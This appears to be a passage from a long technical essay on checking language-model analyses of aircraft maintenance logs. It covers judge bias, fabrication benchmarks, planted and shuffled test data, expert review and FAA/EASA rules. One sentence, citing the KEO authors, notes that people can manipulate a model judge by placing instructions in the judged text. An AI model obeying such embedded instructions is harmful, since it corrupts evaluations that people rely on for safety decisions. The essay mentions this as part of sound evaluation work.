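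Finding no problems at the current interval is weak support for a longer one. Suppose an airline greases a part every 500 flight hours, has found no excessive wear in 300 checks and wants to move to 1,000 hours. Even at 500 hours, that result is consistent with excessive wear in about 1 per cent of checks. It is even weaker evidence about 1,000 hours, because no part has gone that long without grease. The airline could instead extend the interval on a few aircraft and keep measuring their wear every 500 hours. It should not assume that wear will continue at the same rate. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a review of lessons from a crash, lists steady wear among the assumptions that played a role in it.

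Extra maintenance can cause new faults, and it takes mechanics away from other work. Suppose mechanics open 1,000 pumps for an inspection, find 2 seals that are about to fail, and cause a new leak in 1 pump out of every 200. The inspection prevents 2 leaks and causes 5. Stopping it would make the aircraft safer, but a rule that always favoured more maintenance would keep it. To judge whether a task does more harm than good, an analyst can compare the faults recorded shortly after it with those on similar aircraft that have not had it.

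Flight 261 is also a single case that people remember because it ended in a crash. According to the FAA's review, airlines normally adjust their maintenance intervals to suit their operations, and most such changes do not lead to an accident. The jackscrew was unusual because the aircraft had no backup if all the threads failed. The strictest standard of evidence therefore makes sense for parts whose failure could destroy an aircraft or go unnoticed, but an airline does not need the same evidence to inspect reading lights less often.

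Some recommendations make more than one kind of change. For example, "Replace the seal every 1,500 hours instead of inspecting it every 300" schedules replacements and also ends the inspections. The airline should judge ending the inspections separately, by the standard for relaxing maintenance.

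## Testing the system on records with known answers

A tester can check an answer about one record by reading that record. Checking a claim that leaks are the most common fault in OMIn's 2,748 records would mean labeling all of them, which would take about 46 hours at one minute per record. An airline usually asks a model because nobody has labeled the records, so the airline has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

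A reference sample can be used to check a single share or count. It is less help with an open question such as "What seasonal patterns emerge?", because nobody has a complete list of the patterns, and two correct answers can mention different ones. Researchers have therefore often asked a second model to judge the answers. Testers can instead run the system on records they have written or altered, so that they know the right answer in advance.

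### The KEO study

The closest published test of dataset-wide questions on aircraft records is KEO (Knowledge Extraction on OMIn), which Ai and colleagues released in October 2025 and later revised. They used small models to answer the questions so that an organisation could run the system on its own computers: Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion).

GPT-4o built the knowledge graph by reading the records and writing each fact as two things joined by a relation. A record of an engine that quit because its fuel-tank sumps froze might give "engine quit, HAS CAUSE, fuel tank sumps frozen". The prompt allowed 14 relations and listed the things already in the graph to discourage duplicates. To answer a question, the system gave the model the relevant links as text, along with GraphRAG-style summaries of groups of linked things. The researchers compared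 this method with plain retrieval of records and with giving the model no records.

They used 500 records for the graphs and analysed the other 2,248 statistically, looking for failure patterns, seasonal variation and differences between aircraft. GPT-4o then used this analysis to write 83 questions about the whole dataset. One question was how patterns of hydraulic leaks in landing gear vary across aircraft classes and operating environments, which assumes that they do vary. Another 50 questions were each about what action a mechanic could take on a problem from MaintNet, with the recorded action as the reference answer.

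GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged the answers. For the dataset-wide questions, they rated five qualities from 1 to 5, including how well the answer identified themes and combined information from different records, and then gave an overall score. These are the average overall scores with a graph of 100 records:

| Judge | Answering model | No records | Plain retrieval | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
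| GPT-4o | Gemma 3 | 3.70 | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | Phi-4 | 3.68 | 3.90 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | Mistral Nemo | 3.39 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | 4.29 | 4.47 | 4.87 |
| Llama 3.3 | Phi-4 | 4.32 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| Llama 3.3 | Mistral Nemo | 4.13 | 4.32 | 4.39 |

The graph scored highest in every row. With Gemma 3, its lead over plain retrieval is too large to attribute to chance. With Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o as the judge, the lead is only 0.03 points, which could easily be due to chance.

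### What the judges did not see

For the dataset-wide questions, each judge received only the question and the answer, without the records or the researchers' statistics. Suppose one answer states that fuel contamination peaks in winter, when water freezes in the sumps, and another that it peaks in summer, when humid air condenses in half-empty tanks. Both answers are fluent and offer a mechanism, and a judge without the records cannot tell which fits the data.

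The models that received no records still scored 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5 when GPT-4o graded their answers, and 4.1 to 4.3 when Llama 3.3 did. Their answers presumably came from general knowledge of aviation, much of which may be true of aircraft in general, but an airline asks about its own fleet. A score of about 4 is therefore weak evidence that an answer describes the records.

Graph size also made little difference. With GPT-4o as the judge, Gemma 3 scored 4.34 with a graph of 100 records and 4.37 with one of 500. Phi-4 went from 4.08 to 4.09 and Mistral Nemo from 3.77 to 3.86. Ai and colleagues report that performance typically peaked at 200 to 300 records, but the differences are about the size of the noise. The scores without any records, which cannot depend on graph size, varied by up to 0.12 points across the same five tests.

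Five times as many records should make an estimate noticeably more precise. The scores may have stayed flat because a judge without the records cannot tell which figure is more accurate, or because 100 records were enough to show the most common faults. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

The scores therefore cannot show whether the reported patterns are true. Many may be correct, because GPT-4o built the graph from real records and the links gave the answering models real information about what occurred and how often. The researchers' statistics on the 2,248 records could have served as a partial answer key. Annotators also marked the relations in 100 records by hand, including 93 causes and 94 effects by the looser of two counts, and a tester could use these to check the graph.

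GPT-4o wrote the questions, built graphs and judged answers, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own. Llama 3.3 also gave the graph the highest scores, which makes this bias a less likely explanation. But if both models give high scores to broad, well-organised answers, they would agree even if the facts were wrong.

On the 50 action questions, the judges did see the reference answer, and the graph's advantage disappeared. The graph came first in only one of six comparisons, by 0.02 points. Plain retrieval came first in the other five, but scored at most 0.22 points higher than the model with no records. Seeing the reference answer may not have caused the change, because the type of question also differed. The system could retrieve only from OMIn, which mostly describes events rather than repairs, so it may have had little useful material.

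The ranking of the models also depended on the measure used to score the actions. GPT-4o rated Phi-4 highest, at 3.96 to 4.17 depending on the method, but Phi-4 had the lowest word overlap with the recorded actions. Its ROUGE-1 scores were 0.11 to 0.12, compared with about 0.29 to 0.30 for Gemma 3. One likely reason is that the recorded actions are short, so a fuller answer loses points for its extra words.

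Ai and colleagues cite research showing that a language-model judge's verdict can depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, and that people can manipulate the judge by placing instructions in the text. They call human evaluation essential and describe KEO as a decision-support tool whose output a person must validate before any safety-critical use.

### Judges that change their verdicts

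In KEO's evaluation, as in many others, one model writes broad questions about a collection and another judges the answers. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) re-examined evaluations of GraphRAG methods that used this design. One weakness was the questions. Those for a Harry Potter novel included one about how to predict box-office success, which nobody could answer from the book. Forty people rated how well such questions could be answered from the text, and the average was 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for questions written from specific passages.

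The researchers then compared a method called LightRAG with itself, using answers from two separate runs. A fair judge should have found no difference, but the answer shown first won more often, and the two win rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points. A length difference of 25 tokens, in answers averaging about 200, could widen the gap to more than 50 points. When the researchers compared two other methods five times on the same questions, each method won twice and they tied once.

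Together, these biases can produce a convincing false result. In a single trial with GPT-4o mini as the judge, one set of LightRAG's answers beat the other by 90 per cent to 10 when it was longer and always placed first. Four other models made the same mistake.

Zeng and colleagues corrected for this by judging each pair of answers in both orders, matching their lengths, allowing ties and running 25 trials. On a set of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's win rate against plain retrieval fell from the published 67 per cent to 39 per cent, and plain retrieval won more often. Another graph method still beat plain retrieval, though by less than 10 points, and the graph methods gave more comprehensive answers and generally did better on larger collections. Graphs may therefore help with an overview, but less than early tests suggested. The corrected procedure still has no answer key, and lengthening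 a good short answer to match a long one may make the short answer worse.

Newer judges have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* asked two models which of two summaries of meeting transcripts was more comprehensive. GPT-4o chose the graph method's summary 97 per cent of the time when it came first and 12 per cent when it came second. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 44 and 12 per cent. Averaging the results from the two orders removes this effect, but the judges still favoured different methods. GPT-4o chose the graph method's summary 54 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 28 per cent.

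Newer judges may be more consistent, which a tester can check by swapping the order of the answers. KEO's scores for single answers aren't affected by order, but they can still be affected by length. A judge is much more useful with an answer key, because it then only has to decide whether two statements mean the same thing.

### Documents generated from known facts

RIKER, a benchmark introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, creates the answer key before the documents. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, then uses templates to turn these facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The documents are consistent with one another, even when the same sales agent appears in all three kinds. A database query gives the correct answer to each question, and a program scores the responses, so the test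 needs neither a model judge nor human annotators.

About half of the questions ask for a fact from a single document, such as the rent in one lease. Another 40 per cent are aggregation questions, which require combining several documents to count leases, add up rents or find how many leases were active in a given quarter. The rest are fabrication questions, which ask about people or details that are not in the documents. The correct response to these is that the answer is unknown or does not apply, so any specific answer is made up.

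These are some of the results, in per cent. For fabrication, a lower figure is better:

| Model | Length of text | Single document, correct | Aggregation, correct | Fabrication, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32K tokens | 91 | 93 | 41 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 128K | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 200K | 89 | 60 | 15 |
| GLM-4.6 | 32K | 94 | 87 | 10 |
| GLM-4.6 | 128K | 91 | 69 | 23 |
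| GLM-4.6 | 200K | 47 | 20 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32K | 78 | 56 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128K | 65 | 18 | 53 |

Aggregation questions most closely resemble claims about a whole dataset, and accuracy on them fell steeply as the input grew longer, as it did in Oolong. Qwen3-Next-80B found single facts almost as well at 200,000 tokens as at 32,000, but its aggregation score was a third lower. Spot checks of single records would therefore overstate how well the model counts.

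The test is also repeatable. When the program generated three more collections from the same settings, each of the two strongest models checked had scores within 1.5 points of each other across all four collections. So a tester can use new documents if a model may have seen the old ones in training.

The table's 41 per cent fabrication rate for Qwen3-Next-80B at 32,000 tokens is misleading because it comes from only about 11 questions, which the model answered eight times each. When Roig (2026) repeated the test with many more questions in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, the rate was 7 per cent. An airline writing its own fabrication questions should use dozens of different ones, because repeating the same few does not make them more representative.

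Roig tested 35 models with downloadable weights. At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented answers to 1.2 per cent of the fabrication questions and the median model to about 25 per cent. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested invented answers to at least 10 per cent. Models that were good at finding facts could still invent answers often. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91 per cent of the single-document questions correctly and had a fabrication rate of 3 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B answered 90 per cent correctly but had a fabrication rate of 50 per cent.

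Setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of the combinations of model, text length and hardware. Users often choose zero in the hope of more factual answers, but a higher temperature gave less fabrication in 53 per cent of the combinations. Zero also made some models much more likely to repeat themselves endlessly on long texts.

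The study did not include GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and newer models may invent less. RIKER's documents are also much tidier than a mechanic's log, so a system needs to do well on them but could still fail on real records. An airline can use the same method by asking the system about a part, workshop or aircraft that appears in none of its records. If the system reports four leaks at a workshop that does not exist, its other counts may be wrong too.

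### Planting a known pattern

An airline can also create a known answer by changing dates in a copy of its own records. Suppose experts have identified 60 pump-leak entries, 30 from each of two years. The analyst picks 10 of the first year's leak entries at random and changes their dates to the second year, then moves 10 entries about other faults from the second year to the first so that the yearly totals stay the same. The copy now has 20 leaks in the first year and 40 in the second, all described in mechanics' own words.

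The analyst then runs the whole system with the prompt intended for the real analysis. A correct answer to "What changed between the two years?" mentions that leaks doubled. Suppose the analyst makes 20 such copies, choosing different entries each time, and the system reports the rise in 15 of them. Its detection rate for a doubling is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 51 to 91.

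Testing smaller changes shows how large a change must be for the system to detect it reliably. If it finds a rise from 25 leaks to 35 in only 4 of 20 test copies, its failure to mention a rise of that size in the real log is weak evidence that none occurred. The analyst should also check the figures the system reports, because "leaks rose from 12 to 55" could badly mislead an engineer even if leaks did rise.

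The planted rise can also show whether the system invents causes. If the system attributes the doubling to a hot second summer, that explanation must be wrong, because the analyst created the rise by changing dates.

If the log does not contain a particular fault, mechanics should write new entries for it, with their usual abbreviations and misspellings, because entries with identical wording are too easy to find. These entries must go only into a separate copy of the log, because a planted entry in the live log would be a false maintenance record.

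### Shuffling the dates

An analyst can plant patterns in the records to measure what the system misses, and shuffle the dates among the records to measure how often it reports a trend that isn't there. Shuffling keeps the number of entries in each month the same but breaks any link between an entry's date and its contents, so any differences in content between years are due to chance.

Suppose the analyst makes 20 shuffled copies, asks for any notable trends, and the system reports at least one in 12 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 60 per cent, with an interval from 36 to 81. Suppose also that the analyst initially thought it equally likely that the real log did or did not contain a trend. Even if the system never missed a real trend, the fact that it reported one would raise the probability only modestly:

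chance of a real trend = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 62.5%

With a false alarm in only 1 of the 20 copies, the same calculation would give 95 per cent.

The next step is to compare the 12 reports with a careful count of the shuffled records. Suppose that in 5 reports, the counts differ as the system described. These differences arose by chance, so the system needs a stricter threshold for calling something a trend. In the other 7, the reported figures match no count. The system hallucinated these trends, so a program should do the counting instead.

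A system can have a high false-alarm rate even if its output contains nothing invented and every count is exact. The chance of a false alarm calculated earlier for 20 steady fault types was 64 per cent, so twelve alarms in 20 copies would be unsurprising.

The shuffled copies also provide a significance test for a fault chosen in advance. If pump leaks had no real trend, the chance of their rising more in the real log than in any of the 20 shuffled copies would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

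Work-order numbers may reveal the original sequence of a shuffled log, so the analyst should remove them, along with any dates in the text. An entry about ice that now carries a July date may also reveal the shuffle. If five entries describe repeated failed attempts to fix one pump, the analyst should move them as a group, because scattering them would make the shuffled log look steadier than a real one.

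Shuffling the records removes trends caused by changes in recording practice, along with all other trends over time. So if staff are told to start logging every trace of fluid, a system that passed the shuffling test could still mistake the extra entries for a real increase in leaks.

Twenty passes through the MaintNet log for this test take about 1.5 million input tokens, which cost $1.50 at the illustrative price used earlier, plus the cost of the output. If a program has already labelled each record without using its date, the analyst can keep the labels, shuffle the dates in the table and rerun only the step that writes the conclusions. To test comparisons between fleets, the analyst can shuffle the fleet names instead of the dates.

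### Asking again with the records reordered

The order in which a model receives the records should not affect its answer, provided that each record keeps its date. Suppose an analyst pastes in a log and asks how many leaks it contains. Ten runs with the records in the same order give answers between 47 and 52, while ten runs with the records in different orders give answers between 38 and 61. Most of the variation in the second set therefore comes from the order, and this method could not reliably distinguish a year with 40 leaks from one with 60.

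The same check works for rankings. If shaft-seal leaks rank first in all ten reordered runs but four different faults appear in third place, the analyst can report the first-place ranking and leave out the third.

An answer that stays the same when the records are reordered can still be wrong. For example, a model may count "LEAK CHECK GOOD" as a leak whatever order the records are in. The reordering test is mainly useful for systems that read many records at once or summarise them in stages, because order should not affect the labels when a program sends each record to the model separately.

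An analyst using a knowledge graph like KEO's has to rebuild it for each new ordering of the records. GPT-4o received the existing entries each time it added a record, so an early record could influence how it described later ones. A different order could therefore change which fault is most common in the graph.

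## Expert verification before a safety decision

Tests with planted patterns and shuffled dates show how often a system makes errors, but not which sentences of a particular report are wrong. So an airline's engineers have to check the report itself before the airline changes its maintenance.

Suppose the airline's model produces this summary of pump records from two years, each with 20,000 flight hours: "Leaks rose from 40 to 60. Three quarters of this year's leaks were at the shaft seal, and none occurred in flight. The new contractor's overhauls caused the rise. The airline should realign the contractor's pumps and can inspect the others half as often."

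### Checking one claim at a time

The reviewers should first split the summary into claims that could each be true or false independently. It contains six: the rise, the share at the shaft seal, the absence of leaks in flight, the cause, and two recommendations. A reviewer who judges the summary as a whole may accept the last claim because the first looks right.

Each claim about the records needs a list of the record numbers that support it, preferably from the table of labels. To check the claim that leaks rose from 40 in the first year to 60 in the second, the reviewers reread all 100 listed entries against the airline's written definition of a leak. Suppose they remove 3 entries from the first year and 6 from the second, because some describe checks that found no leak and others repeat an earlier entry. That leaves 37 leaks in the first year and 54 in the second.

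The reviewers then look for counterexamples, including among the records the model did not count. There are no records to reread for the claim that no leak occurred in flight, so they search for words such as "cruise", "descent" and "quantity low". One genuine leak in flight would refute the claim. Suppose the reviewers also find 3 missed leaks in the first year and 4 in the second. A program then recomputes the totals as 40 and 58, a ratio of 1.45 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.95 to 2.2.

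Rereading only the records a model flagged can lower a count but not raise it, because it removes false positives without finding the cases the model missed. If an airline investigates any fault that occurs more than 2.8 times per 1,000 flight hours, a model's count of 60 leaks (3.0 per 1,000) would trigger an investigation. If rereading those 60 records confirms only 54 leaks (2.7 per 1,000), the airline would not investigate. But if the model also missed 4 leaks, the correct total is 58 (2.9 per 1,000), which is above the threshold.

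Recomputing also includes checking which entries the program treated as the same. "B737-800", "737-800" and "Boeing 737-800" are one aircraft type, but a program may count them as three. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) describes a knowledge graph of US accident data in which software suggests likely duplicates and people merge them.

The reviewers should check that the flight hours cover the same aircraft as the records. If leased aircraft flew 2,000 of the second year's hours and their owner keeps their logs, those hours should be excluded, which makes the rate 58 in 18,000 hours, or 3.2 per 1,000. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that participants at an industry forum similarly advised against drawing conclusions about performance without checking exposure and how well the data represent the operation.

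Independent evidence has to come from outside the texts the model analysed. For example, the airline's stores department has a record of how many shaft seals it issued each year. If that number stayed flat while recorded leaks rose by 45 per cent, mechanics may have started recording leaks they used to ignore. The claim about the contractor also needs the causal checks described earlier, such as opening some of the pumps.

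A reviewer should also check the report for omissions. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis in cars, found that models often identified the main malfunction but omitted conditions such as a slippery road or poor visibility. They also misjudged how well a driver could avoid the harm, and one such error can change the safety level a part must meet. A report on leaking pumps should likewise state whether another pump can take over and in which phase of flight the leak matters most.

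Finally, somebody has to accept or reject each claim by name:

| Claim | What the review found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks rose from 40 to 60 | 40 and 58, and the rise could still be chance | Accept with the new figures |
| Three quarters were at the shaft seal | 33 of 58 at the seal, 10 elsewhere, 15 with no location | Reword as "57 to 83 per cent" |
| None occurred in flight | One leak in flight | Reject |
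| The contractor's overhauls caused the rise | Seal wear fits, but nobody has measured the shafts | Leave open |
| Realign the contractor's pumps | Depends on the cause | Measure some shafts first |
| Inspect the other pumps half as often | No wear measurements at the longer interval | Reject |

The airline should file this table with the date, the reviewers' names, the prompt, the model version and the list of records. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied a hazard analysis method to AI tools that carry out hazard analyses. The hazards it identified include an unlogged model call, two outputs attributed to different model versions, and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

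### Records the model did not flag

In the earlier example of 10,000 records, the model flagged 585 and missed 10 of the 100 pump leaks. Reviewers who reread only the flagged records would miss the same 10, because those are among the 9,415 unflagged records.

Suppose they also read 300 randomly chosen unflagged records and find no leak, which would happen 72 per cent of the time. By the rule of dividing 3 by the sample size, up to 1 per cent of the unflagged records could describe leaks. That is about 94 leaks, nearly as many as there really are, so this check cannot rule out that the model missed half of all the leaks.

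If the reviewers read a larger random sample of 1,000 unflagged records and found no leaks, up to about 27 leaks could still have been missed. If they read 3,000 and found none, that limit would fall to about 8, but the reading would take 50 hours at a minute per record.

Searching the unflagged records for words such as "leak" or "fluid" finds missed leaks much faster. The 400 matching records include 8 of the 10 missed leaks, and reading them all takes under seven hours.

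The search can also give an estimate of how many leaks remain, by the method that ecologists use to count fish in a lake:

total leaks ≈ found by model × found by search / found by both

Suppose 72 of the 90 leaks that the model found also contain one of the search words, and the search found 8 more that the model missed. The search has found 80 leaks, so the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72 = 100. The reviewers have seen 98 of them, so about 2 remain. This assumes that the leaks the model missed are as likely to contain a search word as the leaks it found. Both the model and the search may miss oddly worded records, in which case more than 2 remain.

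A stratified sample of the remaining 9,015 records can test that assumption where it matters most. Suppose 1,015 of them carry codes for hydraulics, landing gear or flight controls, and the other 8,000 carry codes for items such as seats and lighting. If the reviewers read 250 records from the smaller group and find no leaks, at most about 11 are likely to remain in that group. If they read 50 from the larger group and find none, there could still be hundreds. The reviewers are therefore relying on the codes for those 8,000 records, and they should say so in their conclusions.

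### How well people catch a model's errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to accept wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. An engineer who reviews only the flagged records is making the second mistake.

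There is little direct evidence on maintenance engineers checking a model's analysis of a fleet. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 studies but excluded aircraft maintenance. The closest experiments come from data checking and medicine.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had written the errors themselves. The workers caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those with a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to apply the definitions, although the rules were on every screen.

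The same pattern probably applies to engineers, although they know more about pumps than these workers knew about emissions. A reviewer will find it easier to notice a wrong total than to notice that an entry about a damp fitting does not meet the airline's definition of a leak. The airline could ask reviewers to write down which part of the definition each disputed entry meets.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. In safety work, accepting a false claim is often worse than questioning a true one, so it still seems sensible to let reviewers reject a claim without having to correct it. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. People with less favourable attitudes towards AI caught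 more errors.

Professionals miss errors too. In a simulation, 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained an error or a harmful omission. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with each error, and that the doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error.

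Errors in AI advice can still mislead experts who have been trained to evaluate it critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included such training. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. That half scored 73 per cent, while the doctors with unaltered advice scored 85 per cent.

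Experience helps experts reject wrong suggestions, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had some reason to trust later ones. An airline that begins with a few easy analyses could create the same trust.

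The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many demonstrations of automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, and that the effect was much weaker or absent in studies of experts doing tasks from their own work. The mammogram experiment is an exception. Nobody's health depended on the answers in any of these tests, so an engineer who has to sign for an aircraft may well be more careful, but an airline should not assume so without measuring it.

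Some aids do help experts check a model's answers. In a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a display that showed ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other developers. Half of the cases contained planted errors, and doctors who saw the display scored significantly higher than those who did not. Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact log entry makes checking easy, while a paragraph of reasoning may only make the answer more persuasive.

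### Whether the expert should see the model's answer first

An engineer can review the model's draft, or study the records first and then compare their findings with the draft. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues for studying the records first, out of concern that a reviewer who starts from the draft will spend most of the time verifying the hazards it lists and little time looking for others.

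Siddique expresses this as a formula for the share of hazards that one reviewer and a model find together when the reviewer starts from the draft:

share found = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* × *t* × *h*

Here *m* is the share the model finds, *h* is the share the person would find alone, *a* is the fraction of the person's ability that remains after seeing the draft, and *t* adjusts for the person having less time. With *m* = 0.65, *h* = 0.85, *a* = 0.168 and *t* = 0.6, the model and the person together find 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the person alone. Siddique's figure for independent work is 88 per cent.

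Siddique acknowledges that these numbers are illustrations. The comparison also overstates the advantage of independent work, because the 88 per cent assumes three analysts and the 68 per cent assumes one who is short of time. With a single analyst, the formula for independent work gives 84 per cent, slightly less than that person would find without the model. This result cannot be right, because adding the model's findings to a person's list does not remove anything from it. The argument about attention is still plausible, and it matches the problem with unflagged records.

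The best experiment on the question gave less clear results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's answer first scored 85 per cent, those who gave their own answer first scored 82, and doctors without AI scored 75. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the model's answer first did about 9 per cent better.

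This result does not settle the question for maintenance. The model alone scored about 87 per cent, so doctors gained by following it, and the trial did not deliberately introduce errors to test how doctors responded to them. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance. Deciding first can slightly reduce accuracy when a model is nearly always right, but an independent judgement is more useful when the model is likely to miss a rare fault.

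The doctors also influenced the model. In a sample of cases in which the doctor answered first, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model was anchoring on what the doctor had entered. An airline should therefore keep the engineer's notes out of the prompt. For example, an engineer could read 100 randomly chosen records and write down the main faults before opening the model's report. The review should then start with the points on which the engineer and the model disagree.

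### The objection that experts are slow and fallible

If reviewers miss so many errors and take so long, expert review may add cost and false reassurance without improving safety much. People also miss hazards when no model is involved. Bloomberg Government's *FAA's Failure to Act on Safety Risks Blamed for Midair Collision* (2026) reported that safety officials blamed the January 2025 midair collision near Washington partly on the FAA's failure to monitor and act on risks in that airspace. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), which covers a hazard analysis method, says that confirmation bias makes engineers miss many failures and suggests that a model's proposals could help.

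Expert review takes a manageable amount of time if the reviewers choose which records to read. The 585 flagged records, the 400 from the word search and the stratified sample of 300 add up to 1,285 records, which would take about 21 hours to read at a minute each. Reading all 10,000 would take about 167 hours. The reviewers can also skip claims that don't affect any decision, and spend the most time on any recommendation to relax maintenance.

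Reviewers can miss errors, which is a reason to measure their performance as well as the model's. A colleague can add ten false claims to a draft before the review and remove them afterwards. If the reviewers catch seven, their estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, although with only ten claims the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. If they also find 14 genuine errors, the draft probably contained about 20 (14 / 0.7), provided that the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

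A second reviewer helps most with easy errors. Two people who each independently catch 82 per cent of wrong digits would together miss about 3 per cent. For errors that only 31 per cent of people catch, two reviewers would still miss 48 per cent, and more if both find the same entries confusing. Clearer definitions would probably help more with these errors than a third reviewer.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a quick read and a signature than against a review with a known detection rate. It is also a fair argument for using a model, because a person and a model working separately tend to miss different things.

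### Where the airline makes the decision

US airlines must already run a process that can use a model's analysis. The FAA's *Continuing analysis and surveillance* (2022), the text of rule 121.373, requires each airline to monitor how well its inspection and maintenance programmes work and to correct any deficiency, even when someone else does the maintenance. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the airline's system must include procedures for overseeing contracted work. The airline therefore remains responsible for the leaking pumps even if a contractor overhauled them and a software supplier's model analysed the records.

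The rule requires airlines to achieve a result but lets them choose the method. The FAA's *Developing and Implementing an Air Carrier Continuing Analysis and Surveillance System* (2010), which advises airlines on how to comply, calls this a performance-based format. An airline may use a language model to look for recurring faults, but it must be able to show that its surveillance system as a whole finds and corrects deficiencies.

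Many airlines also have a reliability programme, in which they track rates such as pump removals per 1,000 flight hours and investigate when a rate passes an alert level. If an airline switched from hand coding to a model without adjusting the alert level, the model's labels could suddenly change the rate. It would be safer to run both methods side by side for several months and compare the results. Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation's forum likewise suggested using AI alongside existing methods before relying on it more.

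In the European Union, Regulation 1321/2014 gives similar duties to the organisation that manages an aircraft's continuing airworthiness. The organisation must review the maintenance programme periodically, and for many large aircraft the programme must include a reliability programme. As in the United States, an engineer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to change an approved task or interval.

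### What the FAA and EASA say about AI

As of late 2026, neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) appears to have a binding rule specifically for language models that analyse maintenance records. The duties to analyse the data and correct problems are binding, but they don't mention AI.

| Text | Status | What it means for this work |
|---|---|---|
| US rule 121.373 | Binding | The airline must find and correct deficiencies. Silent on AI |
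| FAA advice on such systems (2010) | Guidance | Explains how to comply, and predates language models |
| FAA conference paper (September 2026) | Information only | Recommends governance boards and lists of AI uses |
| EU Regulation 1321/2014 | Binding | Requires reviews of the maintenance programme. Silent on AI |
| EASA concept paper (March 2024) | Guidance | Covers AI that assists people |
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed | Would first apply in certain aviation domains |

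EASA sorts AI systems into levels from 0 to 3 by how much they do without people. A model that helps an engineer analyse records and reach a decision seems to fit level 1, "AI augmentation and assistance". At level 2 the system itself takes decisions or actions under human oversight, so a program that changed inspection intervals automatically would need much more scrutiny.

According to EASA's consultation page, the proposed specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and would apply first to the aviation domains that the act names. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Until EASA finishes that work, an airline can use the proposed specifications as a checklist but does not have to comply with them.

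The FAA paper warns that AI systems used for safety themselves become "safety-critical components". It also invites other authorities to work on a common framework for testing and verifying AI, which suggests that they do not yet share one. The Flight Safety Foundation report says that AI tools for safety analysis lack a clearly defined route to approval. The report, a non-binding discussion paper, suggests mandatory human review before an AI finding leads to a safety action, a named owner for each use, and keeping the original reports beside the AI's summaries.

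### Documented use

Analysts use an AI assistant, Ask ASIP, in the FAA's internal safety data system. The FAA has rebuilt the system it shares with industry on the same platform, and more than 200 operators contribute data to that shared system. The paper describes the assistant's output as support for experts, but does not report how many records those experts reread, how often they reject an answer, or whether anyone looks for what the assistant missed.

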